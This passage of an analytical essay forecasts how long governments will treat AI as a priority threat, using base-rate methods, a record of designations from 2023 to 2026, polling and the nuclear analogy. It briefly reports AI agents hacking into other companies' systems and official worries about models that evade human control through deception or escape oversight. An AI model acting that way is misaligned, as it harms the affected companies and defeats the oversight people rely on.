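| Is still named | 0.1–12% | 52–100% | 27–99% |
| Has a legal emergency in force | 3.1–6.0% | 73–85% | 54–73% |
| Has its own office | 3.4–4.3% | 80–84% | 64–71% |

The estimates for emergencies and offices are fairly precise because they come from 38 and 251 endings, respectively. The other two are very imprecise. The interval for a new threat's chance of still ranking first in five years includes both 5% and 50%.

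The true uncertainty is larger still, because these intervals treat every year as a separate trial, although the changes were bunched together.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate a rate from a short record. His rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the real ones. After *s* endings in *n* chances, the estimated chance of an ending next time is

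(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The adjusted rate of losing first place is 6/20, or 30%, close to the 28% in the record. The adjusted rate of no longer being named is 2/45, or 4.4%, nearly twice the observed rate. The adjustment matters most when there are very few endings.

To forecast several years ahead, we reapply the rule each year, counting each year the threat survives as new evidence. The chance of still ranking first is 14/20 after one year, 14/20 × 15/21 after two, and so on, which gives 20% after five years and 6% after ten. The ten-year figure is slightly higher than the formula's 4% because each year of survival lowers our estimate of the exit rate. With this method, the ten-year chance of still being named falls from 79% to 66%.

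Laplace's rule works badly when there is no record. It gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first period, so it typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out. The answer also depends on the unit of time. A completely new kind of threat would have a 50% chance of keeping its status for a year if we counted in years, but only about an 8% chance if we counted in months. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a modified rule for events that can happen at any time.

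### Exit rates that fall with age

The formula assumes a constant exit rate, but American emergencies are much more likely to end in their first year than in any later one. For a new emergency, the survival curve is therefore a better guide than the formula.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 4.4% | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| Survival curve | 88% | 72% | 63% |

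The two nearly agree at ten years, but the formula puts a new emergency's risk of dropping off the agenda in its first year at a third of the actual risk.

The data on first place in the assessment are too thin to show whether spells become less likely to end the longer they last. Six spells began after 2006, if we treat the 2019 and 2021 editions as consecutive. Two of the six (33%) ended at the first opportunity. The other four had ten later opportunities to end, and three of them did, a rate of 30% per opportunity.

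The average exit rate can fall over time even if no individual threat becomes more likely to keep first place as it ages. Suppose half of all new leading threats are passing scares, with a 50% chance of losing first place each year, and the other half are lasting dangers, with a 6% chance. The average exit rate in the first year is 28%, the same as in the real record. But most of the scares soon lose first place, so after five years about 96% of the threats still there are lasting dangers.

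| Chance of still ranking first | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threat has a 28% exit rate | 72% | 20% | 4% |
| Half have 50% and half have 6% | 72% | 38% | 27% |

The 4% in the main forecast could therefore be much too low, even if the first-year figure is right. A mixture like this is plausible because the Soviet Union and the 2009 economic crisis were very different kinds of threat.

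### Gott's argument about age

A different approach uses only a thing's present age. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott, an astrophysicist, had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he reasoned that he had arrived at a random moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence. At the start of that middle half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end, a third as long. He therefore predicted with 50% confidence that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

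The argument gives something observed at a random moment a 1/(1 + *Y*) chance of lasting at least another *Y* times its present age. When *Y* is 1, it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. The 95% range for its remaining life runs from 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, tested that range on the 313 national leaders who were in power on May 27, 1993. It was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one still undecided.

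Gott's argument assumes that the forecaster arrives at a random moment, so it fails for a newly named threat. Gott says he wouldn't use it at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Likewise, people forecast how long a new threat will last because a government has just named it. The formula would give the threat a 1 in 53 chance of lasting another year if applied a week after the announcement, and 1 in 366 if applied a day after. The record suggests a 72% chance that the threat will rank first a year later and a 98% chance that it will still be named.

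The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects to the argument even for older things. He agrees that half of all things now in progress have passed the midpoint of their lives, but says this holds only for the whole collection, before anyone looks at a particular thing's age. Once we know its age, he argues, we should take the known durations of similar things, discard those shorter than the present age, and forecast from the rest. This is the calculation that divides one point on a survival curve by an earlier one. By this method, an American emergency that has lasted five years has an 88% chance of lasting five more. Gott's method gives 50%.

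Gott also prefers records of past durations where they exist. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the age formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed that to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. He left 2,795 days later. So even a rough reference class can be more useful than age alone.

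*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, by the philosophers Bradley Monton and Kierland, defends a weaker version of the idea, that greater age often makes a longer future more likely. That fits American emergencies and a study of 2,256 world leaders, quoted by Gott, in which time already spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would keep it. But a threat named this week is too new for its age to help predict how long it will last.

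### Length bias

Estimating how long threats last from those on today's policy agenda gives too high an answer, because a threat that lasts thirty years is thirty times as likely to be on it as one that lasts a single year. Statisticians call this length bias.

In a hypothetical country, the government declares ten emergencies every January. Nine last one year and one lasts thirty. After thirty years, 39 emergencies are in force at any time, nine of them one-year emergencies and thirty of them thirty-year emergencies.

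| | Declared each year | In force at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 year | 9 | 9 |
| Last 30 years | 1 | 30 |
| Share that last 30 years | 10% | 77% |
| Average length | 3.9 years | 23.3 years |

A new emergency has a 90% chance of ending within a year, but an official who looked up the 39 in force would conclude that emergencies typically last for decades.

The same bias shows up in the real list of American emergencies. According to the Brennan Center's dates, sixteen were in force on January 1, 2000, and eleven of those (69%) lasted more than ten years in total. Another twelve had already ended, none of them after more than ten years. So of the 28 emergencies declared before 2000, only eleven (39%) lasted more than ten years.

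The survival curve for emergencies and Lewis's rate for agencies avoid length bias because they follow cases from their creation. A list of today's best-known threats and a forecaster's memory are both subject to it. Length bias makes threats look longer-lived than they are. Leaving out unfinished spells has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Choosing a reference class

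Even with thousands of cases, a forecaster would have to decide which ones to count. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that we can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. For example, a newly named threat might be a leading threat in an intelligence assessment, a priority in defense strategy and the top worry in polls. The records in the preceding sections give very different chances that it will still be first, depending on which of these groups the forecaster counts.

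| Reference class | Record | First after 5 years | First after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American polls on drugs and terrorism | Three spells in first place, none much over a year | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| American intelligence assessments since 2006 | 5 changes in 18 pairs | 20% | 4% |
| British strategies, 2010–2025 | 1 change in 15 years | 71% | 50% |
| American defense strategy, 1947–2018 | 2 endings in about 61 years | 85% | 72% |

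The British figures count terrorism as the first leader and Russia as the second. The defense figures come from two famous cases, the Soviet Union and terrorism, so they are probably too high. But much of the variation in the table comes from differences between the documents, not from bias. They serve different purposes and come out at different intervals, so first place means something different in each.

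Philosophers usually treat the reference-class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases, but Hájek argues that most rival views have their own versions of it. Subjectivism, for example, treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A subjectivist can give the new threat a 40% chance without naming a class, but if asked why 40% and not 80%, they will probably compare the threat to some past cases and not to others.

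Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. His team estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team finished eight years later.

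The first estimates were based on what Kahneman calls the inside view, which starts from the details of the case, while the expert's answer was based on the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. In Flyvbjerg's three-step procedure for taking the outside view, the forecaster picks a class of past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and compares the new case with that distribution. The class has to be large enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for the cases to be comparable.

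This works well for planning an ordinary railway because many similar railways exist. Rail projects cost about 45% more than forecast on average, so planners know roughly how much to add. Forecasts of how long threats will stay on the agenda have no such record of errors to correct for, and comparable cases are scarce. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing the reference class "involves both art and science", even for infrastructure projects, which have far better data.

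A forecaster can still reduce the problem by deciding what the forecast is for. A ministry deciding whether to hire permanent staff for a new threat should start from how long agencies survive, and a company worried about sanctions should start from how long emergencies last. Neither needs to know whether the threat will still be on the first page of an intelligence report. If the question is about rank, the forecast should specify the document, because the five-year chance is 20% for an intelligence assessment and 85% for a defense strategy.

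The last step is to adjust for what is special about the threat, such as how fast the underlying danger is changing. Flyvbjerg gives two warnings that apply to AI. A good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

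## AI as a priority threat, 2023 to 2026

A forecaster has to know which status AI holds, and how long it has held it, before applying any of these rates to it. Governments first gave AI prominent designations of its own in 2023, and several changed their approach in 2025. In 2026, intelligence chiefs in the United States, Britain and China described AI as a security threat, though neither the American nor the British chiefs ranked it first.

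### The designations of 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI. It required companies training the largest models, those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests. The order defined the models of concern as those that might evade human control through deception, find and exploit flaws in software, or help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon.

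Two days later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again, but accepted no limits on what they could build.

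Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own the same week. Neither was created by statute. In Lewis's American data, agencies created by executive action were about twice as likely to end as those created by statute, so both institutes started from a weak position. Biden's order was weaker still, because the next president could revoke it by signing another order. Only the August 2023 order on investment in Chinese technology rested on a newly declared emergency, and it concerned AI in a rival country.

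### The change of course in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump signed an order making American dominance in AI government policy.

Both institutes lost "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, British ministers renamed theirs the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or free speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new instructions covered cyber and biological risks and the study of foreign AI systems. Both still count as surviving under Lewis's rule despite these changes.

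The titles of the international summits changed too. Governments met for an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023, an AI Seoul Summit in 2024, an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Seoul title dropped "Safety" while Biden was still president, so Trump's election can't explain the whole shift. Titles are also poor evidence of what officials fear. Britain, for example, refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text didn't address national security enough.

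By the end of 2025 the White House was treating AI mainly as a race. In November Trump signed an order for the "Genesis Mission", a program to speed up science with AI that he compared to the Manhattan Project. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) described the order as part of a low-regulation strategy for staying ahead of China. The White House was also looking for legal ways to stop US states from regulating AI. In December the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, told agencies to hire more technologists. Bogardus's *Trump team plans ‘US Tech Force’* (2025) reported that winning the race had become a top priority across the government.

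But officials in both countries kept working on the dangers. In its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the renamed American center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. The same month, the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, went further in his annual speech that October. He said the service needed to study the danger that AI systems acting on their own might one day escape human control, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). He added that he wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility. He also described a significant rise in hostile states using AI for cyberattacks and propaganda, according to techUK's *MI5 Director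 General issues latest threat update*.

### The American assessment of March 2026

The American intelligence agencies gave AI much more space in their 2026 assessment than in the two previous editions. It appears in the second chapter, on technology. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI "a major subtheme" that affects other threats, such as those from China and Russia, which is a weaker claim than the one in its headline.

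| Edition | What the agencies wrote about AI |
|---|---|
| 2024 | It could help rivals develop chemical weapons and new materials, and help governments repress critics abroad |
| 2025 | China had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030; Russia was using AI against drones |
| 2026 | It is a "defining technology for the 21st century"; armies have used it in recent wars to help choose targets; China is the most capable competitor |

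As AI rose in the assessment, the AI threats that officials emphasized changed. In 2024, officials told senators at length about AI-made propaganda and election interference. Defense One found almost nothing on either topic in the 2026 edition or at the hearing, and noted that the administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. The 2026 edition therefore looks like a promotion if the threat is defined as "AI", but like a removal if it is defined as "AI disinformation".

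AI has never ranked first in this series, so the 28% exit rate for first place does not yet apply to it. The lower exit rate for threats that are merely named is more relevant, although it was calculated from threats that had once ranked first.

While the intelligence agencies were listing AI among the threats to the country, other parts of the government were buying it. The Pentagon announced in May that eight AI companies would supply its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June Trump signed an order on innovation and security that told agencies to prioritize defending military and civilian computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

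### The warnings of September and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the alarm came from the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Several current and former Anthropic employees then warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the speed of development "reckless", wrote about loss of control, and asked for new models to come more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

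These warnings are not official threat designations, which company executives have no power to make. They did force governments to respond, but the US and Chinese governments both discussed something else in their responses.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning the day after Amodei's. Chen wrote that "hostile forces" were using AI to spread rumors, and that foreign intelligence agencies were using it to collect state and commercial secrets. He singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking ability. He called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to an AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. His remedy was for China to control its own key technologies, including advanced chips. He didn't mention a danger to human survival or propose slowing down.

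Trump repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax". On September 21 he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main obstacle, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026). He then told the United Nations that his government would reject any global scheme to control AI.

Around the start of October, Trump met technology executives and signed an accord with six companies. The companies promised to let independent auditors check whether their systems worked as designed. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that they also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, but the second promise addresses the danger that Trump had dismissed.

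On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the name he now prefers for AI. Its task is to coordinate the government "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Kupor; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and the Pentagon's head of research.

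The announcement didn't specify the force's powers. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) reports that Clayton expected the force's methods to develop through discussion, as banks' risk models did through discussion with regulators, and that the force would examine existing law and possible action by Congress. Clayton also argued that the risks of AI grow when the United States isn't ahead.

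It's debatable whether the force counts as a dedicated body for a threat. A researcher counting offices would include it. But the danger it exists to prevent is another country taking the lead in AI, and a president who thinks the other dangers are a hoax could close it as easily as he opened it.

Clayton's double role may matter more than the force itself. As director of national intelligence, he is responsible for the next threat assessment, and the top threat changed in four of the six assessments that were a director's first. If he is still director in 2027, AI is more likely to move up the list than in an ordinary year, though he might describe the threat as China's AI.

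### MI5's third centre

McCallum discussed AI again in his next annual speech, on October 13, 2026, and announced that MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The centre had opened earlier in the year, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, so the September warnings may have played no part in its creation.

The centre draws on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its assessments are meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", as McCallum put it in remarks quoted by Rediff. A single centre should also stop agencies from giving ministers conflicting advice. Ministers still decide how to respond to threats, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which relays a Politico Europe report.

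MI5 already housed a centre for terrorism, created in 2003, and one for threats from foreign states, created in 2017. It has now added a third, for AI, and kept both of the others. McCallum still called Russia "aggressor number one" and said MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in ten years. This is a clear case of accumulation, since AI got a staff and a mandate while an older threat kept first place.

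McCallum gave the greatest weight to the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons, which hasn't happened yet. In answering questions, he distinguished two versions of this risk, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Terrorists with little skill might get hold of dangerous knowledge that already exists, or AI might design new pathogens. He treated the alignment problem separately, as a risk from AI itself, and said people had no experience of facing anything smarter than they are.

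### Misuse, rivalry and loss of control

These officials all used the word "AI", but often worried about different things. The table sorts their concerns by where the harm would come from. Misuse means someone attacks people or institutions with AI. Rivalry means another country gains an advantage by having better AI. Loss of control means a system does harm nobody intended.

| Designation | Misuse | Rivalry | Loss of control |
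|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Models that evade control by deception |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cybersecurity, biotechnology | Not named | Systems that don't follow human intent |
| MI5 speech, October 2025 | States' cyberattacks and propaganda | Not a focus | Autonomous systems that escape oversight |
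| American assessment, March 2026 | Extortion with an AI tool, in the director's testimony | China's progress | A warning about autonomy in weapons |
| Chen's article, September 2026 | Rumors, spying, hacking | The "main battleground" | Not named |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Not named | Keeping the American lead | Only in the companies' accord |
| MI5's centre, announced October 2026 | Biological weapons above all | Not a focus | The alignment problem |

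Misuse appears in nearly every row. Security services are better equipped for it than for the other concerns because a person or a government is behind the attack. Misuse sometimes overlaps with rivalry. For example, Chen's complaint about Claude Mythos is partly a fear of being hacked and partly an objection that American companies have the better model.

American companies should build AI faster if the danger is that China will get ahead, but perhaps slow down if the danger is that nobody can control the AI they build. The scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire tries to reconcile the two concerns by arguing that a slower American industry would slow China's as well, but Trump plainly doesn't accept that argument.

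A forecast that "AI" will still be on official threat lists in five years could therefore come true even if governments do nothing about their own systems. They might keep naming AI every year because they fear each other's systems, which would disappoint many of the people worried about AI today.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

In September 2026, 1% of Americans named a problem related to computers or technology when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. The same month, 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These figures imply that at most about one in fifty of those concerned would have named computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

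Other polls fall between the two. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a question Gallup asked workers. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, which covers an AP-NORC poll, both concern registered voters before the November elections. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults.

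| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| Computers or technology are the country's most important problem | 1% |
| Technology may make my job obsolete (workers) | 27% |
| New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress (voters) | About 40% |
| AI is very important to my vote (voters) | 44% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| I'm concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
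| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards | 86% |

The share of people who cite AI rises as poll questions require less choosing between issues. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but its September answers add up to 133%, so people gave only about 1.3 each on average, and naming AI usually meant leaving out other problems. The government and poor leadership took 30%, the cost of living 13%, the economy in general 11% and immigration 10%. Quinnipiac's respondents don't have to choose, since a person can be concerned about AI, inflation and many other things at once.

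Pew also asked voters to rate each issue separately, and AI came eleventh of sixteen. The economy was very important to 84% of voters. AI was just behind gun policy (45%) and ahead of the environment and climate (41%).

The two questions also cover different times, since Gallup asks about the problem facing the country today and Quinnipiac asked about what future systems could do. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in twenty years can consistently say they are very concerned and name grocery prices as the biggest problem now. In the Politico poll, the most common of the three levels of extinction risk was "moderate", at 26%. Even a belief that alarming evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about grocery prices.

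Gallup's 1% probably understates concern about AI a little, because some people name one of its effects instead. Workers who expect a machine to take their job might answer "jobs", and the share of workers with that fear rose seven points in a year. But only 1% of the public named unemployment or jobs and another 1% named national security, so the total would be about 3% even if all of them were thinking of AI. Answers about the cost of living could include more concern about AI, since people blame data centers for higher electricity bills. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centers nearby, while 8% like them.

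Timing may also explain some of the gap, though I doubt it explains much. Gallup's September polls in 2024 and 2025 ran for about the first half of the month. If the 2026 poll did the same, many of its interviews came before the warnings from Amodei and others had spread.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March.

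Terrorism showed the same kind of gap in 2010, when almost nobody named it as the top problem but most people still said it mattered to their vote. Terrorism had once led the polls, but AI has had no such peak, so there is no burst of public attention to fade. In that respect AI is more like China, which officials treat as a major threat but few people name to pollsters.

The public's view of what kind of danger AI poses is closer to MI5's than to the White House's. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue.

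Opinion on AI shows signs of the partisan division that Goss and Lacombe think kept gun control on the agenda. Pew Research Center found that AI is very important to 54% of voters who support Democratic candidates and 34% of those who support Republicans. But in the Politico poll, the same share of people on the left and on the right, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

### One spell or two

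Whether AI's record since 2023 is unbroken depends on which designation one follows through 2025.

| What is counted | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the American threat assessment | Named in 2024 | Named | Named more prominently |
| Britain's AI institute | Opened in November 2023 | Renamed | Still working, with MI5 among its partners |
| Biden's order on safe AI | Signed in October 2023 | Revoked in January | Not reinstated |
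| "Safety" in the summit's title | Dropped in 2024 | Absent | Absent |

AI's time as a named security threat is best read as a single spell, because officials named it every year from 2023 to 2026 and the British institute stayed open throughout. Counting from the Bletchley Declaration, the spell had lasted about three years and one month by early December 2026. It was still running then, so it is censored, meaning that its full length is unknown.

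The gap in 2025 appears in presidential policy and summit diplomacy, which did change. The summit titles don't show AI returning as a priority threat in 2026 either. Governments met in New Delhi under the heading of "impact" a month before the American intelligence agencies gave AI its largest role yet in their assessment, so diplomats and intelligence officials were apparently following different agendas.

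Loss of control has stayed on the agenda longer in Britain than in the United States. Britain signed a declaration about it in 2023 and funded research on it in 2025, and the head of MI5 spoke about it in two successive years. In the United States, Biden's order made it an official concern for less than fifteen months, which counts as a completed spell of 1.2 years if that designation is the measure. It's hard to say that a second spell has begun, because the March assessment dealt mainly with rivals and weapons, and in the autumn the president was still calling the warnings a hoax.

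## Whether AI is too different for the base rate to apply

People who think threats rotate and people who think they accumulate both use past cases as a guide to AI. A third view is that AI is so unlike communism, drugs or terrorism that how long those threats stayed on official lists is almost no guide to how long AI will stay there.

The core of the argument is that the prospect of an actor smarter than people is "genuinely novel", as MI5's Ken McCallum put it, according to LBC. The earlier threats came from hostile people, epidemics or economic trouble. Hostile people run out of money, make peace or lose wars, and epidemics subside. If the danger comes from systems that grow more capable every year, it may never end in any of those ways.

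AI's differences from earlier threats are a good reason to distrust forecasts of how dangerous it will be, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of how long governments will designate it a priority threat, because governments still make those decisions much as they did before. First place in the American intelligence assessment changed six times between 2006 and 2026. Only one of those changes, the one after the economic crisis of 2009, clearly happened because the leading threat had eased. New presidents, new directors and new report layouts explain much of the rest, and these will keep coming however AI develops.

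Setting aside the record of earlier threats also leaves a forecaster with only AI's own short history. Officials named AI as a threat every year from 2023 to 2026, so it could have dropped off their lists three times and did not. From this, Laplace's rule gives AI a 44% chance of still being on official lists after five years and a 29% chance after ten. At the adjusted exit rate for earlier threats, 4.4% a year, those chances would be 80% and 64%. Treating AI as unique therefore roughly halves the estimate, only because it has just three years of history.

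### Nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1989

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison because, like AI, they were a powerful new technology that alarmed some of its inventors and kept improving. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about how to govern AI, but the same history also shows how long people stayed afraid of the weapons.

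*From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), describes a decade of growing American fear after hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash across the Pacific in 1954. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk. That year, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem.

In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. By 1965 only 16% of poll respondents named war, and the issue soon vanished from the list of problems people named. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war.

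Magazines followed the same course. Mueller counted the articles on nuclear topics in an index of American periodicals.

| Period | Articles per year |
|---|---|
| 1961–1963 | Over 400 |
| 1964 | Under 200 |
| 1967 | About 120 |
| 1972–1978 | 71 on average |
| 1981 | 318 |
| 1983 | 665 |

Meanwhile, the weapons multiplied and improved. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although a moratorium covered part of the earlier period. It also learned to put several accurate warheads on one missile. Mueller quotes the historian Spencer Weart, who knew of no other well-documented case in which people around the world so abruptly began to ignore "facts that continued to threaten their very survival".

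Boyer rejects the popular explanations that concern about nuclear war fell because people numbed themselves to such a terrible prospect or because the arms industry shaped opinion. Both influences were also present in the fearful years, so neither can explain why concern fell when it did. Similarly, if concern about AI drops in 2028, lobbying by AI companies won't be enough to explain the drop unless the lobbying also changed.

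Boyer offers five reasons of his own, and most of them have a possible equivalent for AI.

| Reason | After 1963 | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming progress | Treaties limited tests and missile numbers while the weapons improved | Voluntary accords and talks between governments |
| Lost immediacy | Tests moved underground and officials played down civil defense | None yet, since people meet AI every day |
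| The "peaceful atom" | 37 nuclear power plants were running by 1973 | Medical, scientific and commercial uses |
| Reassuring strategy | Officials presented deterrence as a stable way to live with the bomb | A theory of stability between AI powers |
| A more vivid issue | The Vietnam War took over the news and the protest movement | Another war, or a recession |

Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some campaigners were simply exhausted after a decade of work.

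The loss of interest was partly reasonable. Boyer concedes that fear depends on how likely people think the weapons are to be used, as well as on how many there are, and relations with Moscow did improve after 1963. Mueller argues that fear followed political tension much more closely than the size of the arsenals. The revival of fear in the early 1980s supports him. The larger arsenals had already been in place for about a decade when people became alarmed by a plan to put a few hundred shorter-range missiles in Europe and by Ronald Reagan's talk of prevailing in a nuclear war.

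That alarm faded too. In *Fallout*, Boyer (1998) counts three cycles of fear: after Hiroshima, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and in the early 1980s. The last one ended after Reagan proposed a missile shield, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the two leaders agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. When Boyer taught a seminar on nuclear weapons in 1988–89, he found that his students hardly thought about the subject. He concluded that the antinuclear movement "collapses each time there is a small step toward ameliorating the threat".

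He also thinks campaigners contributed to the collapse by concentrating on global nuclear war. When that fear faded, people forgot about regional nuclear wars and radioactive waste too. Campaigners who present AI mainly as a danger to human survival run a similar risk. Reassuring news about the risk of extinction could reduce concern about cyberattacks and bioweapons, even if those dangers were growing.

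The nuclear case therefore supports different forecasts for the public and for the government. Public fear lasted about nine years from 1954, was low for about fifteen years and then returned. The government treated Soviet nuclear weapons as a danger throughout, and kept the Soviet Union at the center of defense planning until 1991. If AI follows this pattern, years of low concern in polls will be weak evidence about whether officials are still working on it.

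### What the nuclear comparison misses

Hatz lists the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have one purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled the bomb from the start, but private companies develop most AI. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and it changes faster. People also don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after the destruction of Hiroshima.

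The last two objections affect duration most directly, but in opposite directions. One concerns how software spreads. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It calls this speed of spread the key difference from nuclear technology. An AI treaty would therefore be harder to verify than a ban on open-air nuclear tests, so governments may never reach a settlement like the one that calmed people in 1963. That should keep AI a priority for longer.

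But a step can calm people without solving the problem. The test ban did, though it left both arsenals intact. The AI companies' voluntary accord with the White House could have a similar effect even if it changed little about the systems. So could a planned protocol with China, announced by the Treasury secretary in 2026, to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups (The Cipher Brief, 2026).

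The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima should shorten AI's time on the list. Officials in 1946 could point to two ruined cities, but the AI-enabled bioweapons that most worry MI5 have not yet appeared. A new government can more easily drop a threat that rests on forecasts, as the American government dropped climate change in 2025.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful without being close, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about policies that failed, and examples of ambitious proposals that leaders took seriously. One proposal Hatz describes, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts nuclear deterrence by having rivals threaten each other's AI infrastructure. A loose analogy is enough for generating ideas, but the nuclear case can help estimate how long AI will stay on the agenda only if the two cases are alike in whatever made concern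 last or fade. The three cycles of nuclear fear are also part of a single history, so they don't count as three independent cases.

### Growing capabilities and repeated incidents

AI systems keep getting more capable, so they will probably keep causing new incidents, which should keep AI a priority for longer. Terrorism offers some support for this, since new attacks helped keep it at about a quarter of its peak in the polls five years after September 2001. Parliaments also ask more questions about a problem when it gets worse.

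Growing capability isn't enough to keep a threat on the agenda. Nuclear missiles became more accurate every year while people stopped thinking about them, largely because nothing happened that people could see. AI differs because companies and the public use it constantly, and its failures and misuses come to light. CNA reports that MI5 has already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance.

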